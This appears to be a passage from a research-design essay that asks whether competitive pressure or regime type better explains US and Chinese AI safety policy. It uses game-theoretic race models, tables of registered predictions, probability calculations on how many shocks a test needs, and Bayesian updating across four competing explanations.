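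A study therefore needs a separate measure, for each government, of how far ahead or behind its leadership thinks it is. A panel of specialists could estimate this every three months from speeches, reported briefings and research budgets. The panel should not use AI safety policy as evidence, because that is the outcome under study. Estimates for Beijing will be less certain, and the panel should publish a range.

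### What formal models of the race predict

Mathematical models of AI races usually leave regimes out, but they show which assumptions produce the override claim. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

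When the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore pays to accelerate if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 8, each country gains by accelerating even when it is certain its rival will not. If c is 15, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this second structure, which they call a trust dilemma. If they are right, a verified agreement should slow both countries down. If c is 8, the agreement would also need a penalty, because both countries would still want to cheat.

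Abraham and colleagues give the two countries identical payoffs, so their model has no regime effect, but one is easy to add. Suppose an accountable government counts the danger as a loss of 15 points, while a personalist leader, who expects to escape some of the consequences, counts it as a loss of 8. The personalist leader then accelerates even if the rival is careful, while the accountable government accelerates only if the rival does. Once the rival accelerates, the danger exists whatever the other country does, so c does not affect the decision, and accelerating still gains 12 points.

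This is a simple case of the override claim, and it holds only if a country cannot reduce the danger by holding back alone. It also shows how a race between two states can hide a regime effect. The accountable government knows that the personalist leader will accelerate, so it accelerates too. An observer sees the same conduct from both, even though the accountable government would have stayed careful if its rival had and the personalist leader would have accelerated anyway.

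Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the opposite assumption about danger, that the safety of the winner determines the outcome. In their model each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a winner that paused to put safety first has none, so one state can reduce the danger by itself.

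Let C be the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely, and let P be the leading state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. When the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to win, the equations of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leading state pauses even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ 19.7 × (1 − P) − 1

In an even race P is 0.5, so C must be at least 8.9. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, C needs to be only about 1. The same equations give thresholds for the state that is behind, and together they produce these outcomes:

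| Cost of losing control (C) | Even race | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 4 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

If systemic pressure explains risk-taking, a state's position in the race determines whether it pauses, so the United States and China would swap roles if China took the lead and everything else stayed the same. If there is a strong regime effect, the same state would remain the more cautious one whoever was ahead. Epoch AI's direct comparison shows that China has not overtaken the United States since 2023, so nobody has yet been able to run this test.

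A researcher has to measure C before using the model, because otherwise the model can fit almost any conduct. Trump's refusal to slow down while he thought America was far ahead does not refute the model, since he may have thought C was low. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger have been rising. Much of their evidence consists of open letters, polls and official acts from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden order that Trump later revoked. A regular survey of officials would be better evidence. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the model leaves out differences in belief and politics inside each state, which is where a regime effect would enter.

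The two models predict different responses to a frightening accident when the countries have no agreement. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, neither country slows down as long as it expects the other to accelerate. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a clear lead may slow down alone. An American slowdown without a Chinese one would therefore count against the mechanism that produces the override in the first model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time to a similar set of games and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

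Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. With c at 8, accelerating against a careful rival gains 4 points if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, countries have reason to stay careful as long as careful development earns at least 0.44 points more from ordinary products than accelerated development does in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 4 points. The model therefore predicts that a breakthrough in a country's own laboratories could make its government less careful by making AGI seem close.

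### Predictions to register

In the table, "pressure" means pressure as leaders perceive it. The predictions assume that the democracy is the more cautious state in calm periods. The override claim is also an interaction, so the third row describes the opposite kind, in which pressure widens the gap between regimes. An asterisk marks a prediction that appears only once in its column.

| View | Rival's surprise breakthrough | Verified fall in pressure | New leader under steady pressure | Accident that alarms both sides | Third countries |
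|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure overrides regime | Both take more risk, with a larger rise in the democracy* | Both take less risk, with a larger fall in the democracy* | No change, even if the checks on the leader change | Both react alike | Regimes differ only where threat is low* |
| Regime dominates | Little change in either* | Little change in either | Risk-taking changes if the checks do | The democracy slows more | Regimes differ equally at every level of threat* |
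| Pressure widens the regime gap | Both take more risk, with a larger rise in the autocracy* | Both take less risk, with a larger fall in the autocracy* | Risk-taking changes if the checks do | The democracy slows more | Regimes differ most where threat is high* |
| Companies or technology drive both | Both take more risk, about equally, and as much after a domestic breakthrough* | Little change in either | No change | Both react alike | Conduct depends on whether leading developers work there* |

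In theory, the four views each predict a different response to a rival's breakthrough, but secrecy can distort the comparison. In the example with waived tests, both governments reacted identically, yet the recorded rise was 16 points in the democracy and 6 in the party-state, which looks like the pattern in the first row. The ratios were equal, so the researchers should register a prediction about ratios as well as differences.

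A verified fall in pressure is the best test of the override claim, because it should reveal any regime effect masked by the pressure. But governments sign agreements partly because they already want to slow down, so the researchers should start measuring before negotiations begin. They should also look for falls in pressure that nobody arranged, such as the public failure of a rival's most important project.

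An agreement would also test the idea that companies drive both states. If two governments stop competing but their companies do not, that idea predicts little change in how quickly models reach the market. Expert surveys rarely distinguish competition between states from competition between companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" was among the five most severe, and the experts put the chance that it leads to catastrophe within five years at 16.6% on average. But the survey defined it as competition by AI developers or by "state-like actors", so the answers cannot show which kind worried the experts.

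A new leader tests the regime explanation only if the checks on the leader also change. The United States will have a new president by January 2029, but under the same constitution. It would be more informative if Congress became able to block the president, or if China's next leader had to share power with colleagues. In either case, the regime explanation predicts stricter safety duties even if the rival is as threatening as before.

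Accidents help least, because the views within each of two pairs make the same prediction. An accident can also change the perceived danger and the perceived threat from the rival at the same time, as the Hugging Face break-in probably did, so the specialists should estimate both before and after each accident.

### How many shocks would be enough

The United States and China are only two states, but they may experience several shocks. Suppose the researchers predict that one named country will show the larger response every time. If regime made no difference and nothing else favoured either country, each shock would be like a coin toss. The probability that all five of five independent shocks produced the larger response in the named country would be:

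(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3.1%

With four shocks, the probability of a perfect record by chance would be 1 in 16, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Naming the country in advance matters because, if the researchers would have accepted a perfect record in either country, the probability with five shocks doubles to 6.3%.

Even a strong regime effect could easily fail this test. If the named country responds more on 80% of occasions, the chance that it does so on all five is only about 33% (0.8⁵). A result of four out of five would therefore fail the test but be poor evidence against the regime explanation.

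AI shocks are also hardly independent. The same leaders may face several in a row, and an export control or safety institute created in response to one shock is still in place at the next. Suppose that half the time the previous result repeats, and that otherwise a coin toss decides which country responds more. Each result then has a 75% chance of matching the last, and the chance that the named country has the larger response all five times is 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 16%.

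The coin toss also assumes that the countries don't differ in any other way that matters. If China is behind throughout and states that are behind react more strongly, China may show the larger response all five times even if there is no regime effect. The study needs shocks that reach each country both while it is ahead and while it is behind, and enough of these may take a long time to occur.

Researchers must choose the shocks by a rule that ignores the reaction to them. The rule could include every release that narrows the gap between the countries' best models by at least five points on the Artificial Analysis index within a day. Researchers should not include Kimi K3 merely because it alarmed Silicon Valley. K3 also appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, so a change in American policy that autumn could be a reaction to a stronger rival, to a frightening accident at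 home, or to both.

Researchers can add cases without waiting for more shocks by studying third countries. Suppose they choose four democracies and four autocracies that face similar threats, and rank them by how much each relaxes its safety duties after a breakthrough. If regime were unrelated to the ranking, the four autocracies would take the top four places by chance 1 time in 70, or 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four countries from eight. With three countries of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 20.

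These countries also have to be reasonably independent. Members of the European Union share an AI law, so France and Germany should count as one case. A country that relies on American chips or military protection may copy American policy or obey American demands, whatever its own institutions. Most third countries are not trying to build the most capable models. Those under little pressure can reveal a regime effect in calm conditions, but testing the override claim also requires countries that feel seriously threatened by a rival's AI. South Korea might qualify among the democracies, but the comparison would also require an autocracy in a similar position.

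### Results that should change minds

The researchers should define "almost nothing" before they collect any data. They might say that pressure overrides regime if the gap between regimes under high pressure is less than a quarter of the gap under low pressure. If the gap is 20 points under low pressure, a gap of 3 points under high pressure would support the claim and a gap of 12 would contradict it.

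People who believe that systemic pressure overrides regime effects should give up that view if the gap in risk-taking between the two governments stays wide when both believe the race is close. They should also give it up if stronger checks on a leader repeatedly lead to stricter safety duties while the rival remains just as threatening.

People who think regime matters most should abandon that view if large changes in the checks on leaders make no difference in either calm or dangerous periods, and if third countries with different institutions behave alike at every level of threat. If regime differences disappear only among threatened countries, the claim that pressure overrides regime is correct, and regime still matters in calm periods. Those who expect pressure to widen the gap between regimes should change their minds if it narrows instead.

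The explanation based on companies or technology would be weakened if an agreement between governments slowed development in both countries while companies at home competed as hard as before. It would gain support if a domestic competitor's breakthrough led to as many waived tests as a foreign rival's.

The most likely result, that both governments relax their rules by about the same amount after the next breakthrough, would be less helpful. Suppose the researchers first give each of the four views a 25% chance. They then judge that this result is 30% likely under the override claim, 10% likely if regime dominates, 10% likely if pressure widens the gap, and 60% likely if companies or technology drive both states. The probabilities of the four views become 27%, 9%, 9% and 55%. This does not settle the question, and a reader who chose slightly different likelihoods could rank the override claim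 first.

If both governments then tightened their rules after a verified agreement, and the democracy tightened them more, the researchers might judge that result 50% likely under the override claim, 10% likely under each of the next two views and 5% likely under the last. The probability of the override claim would rise to 75%, and that of the explanation based on companies or technology would fall to 15%.

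The researchers cannot control whether an agreement is reached or when a leader gains or loses power. If the next five years bring only breakthroughs and accidents, the study may be unable to rule out either the override claim or the explanation based on companies. Missing Chinese data could lead to the same result, and the researchers should then report that they could not measure the outcome, rather than record a missing waiver as caution or a missing test as recklessness. Internal documents might eventually show which considerations influenced officials, but perhaps not for decades.
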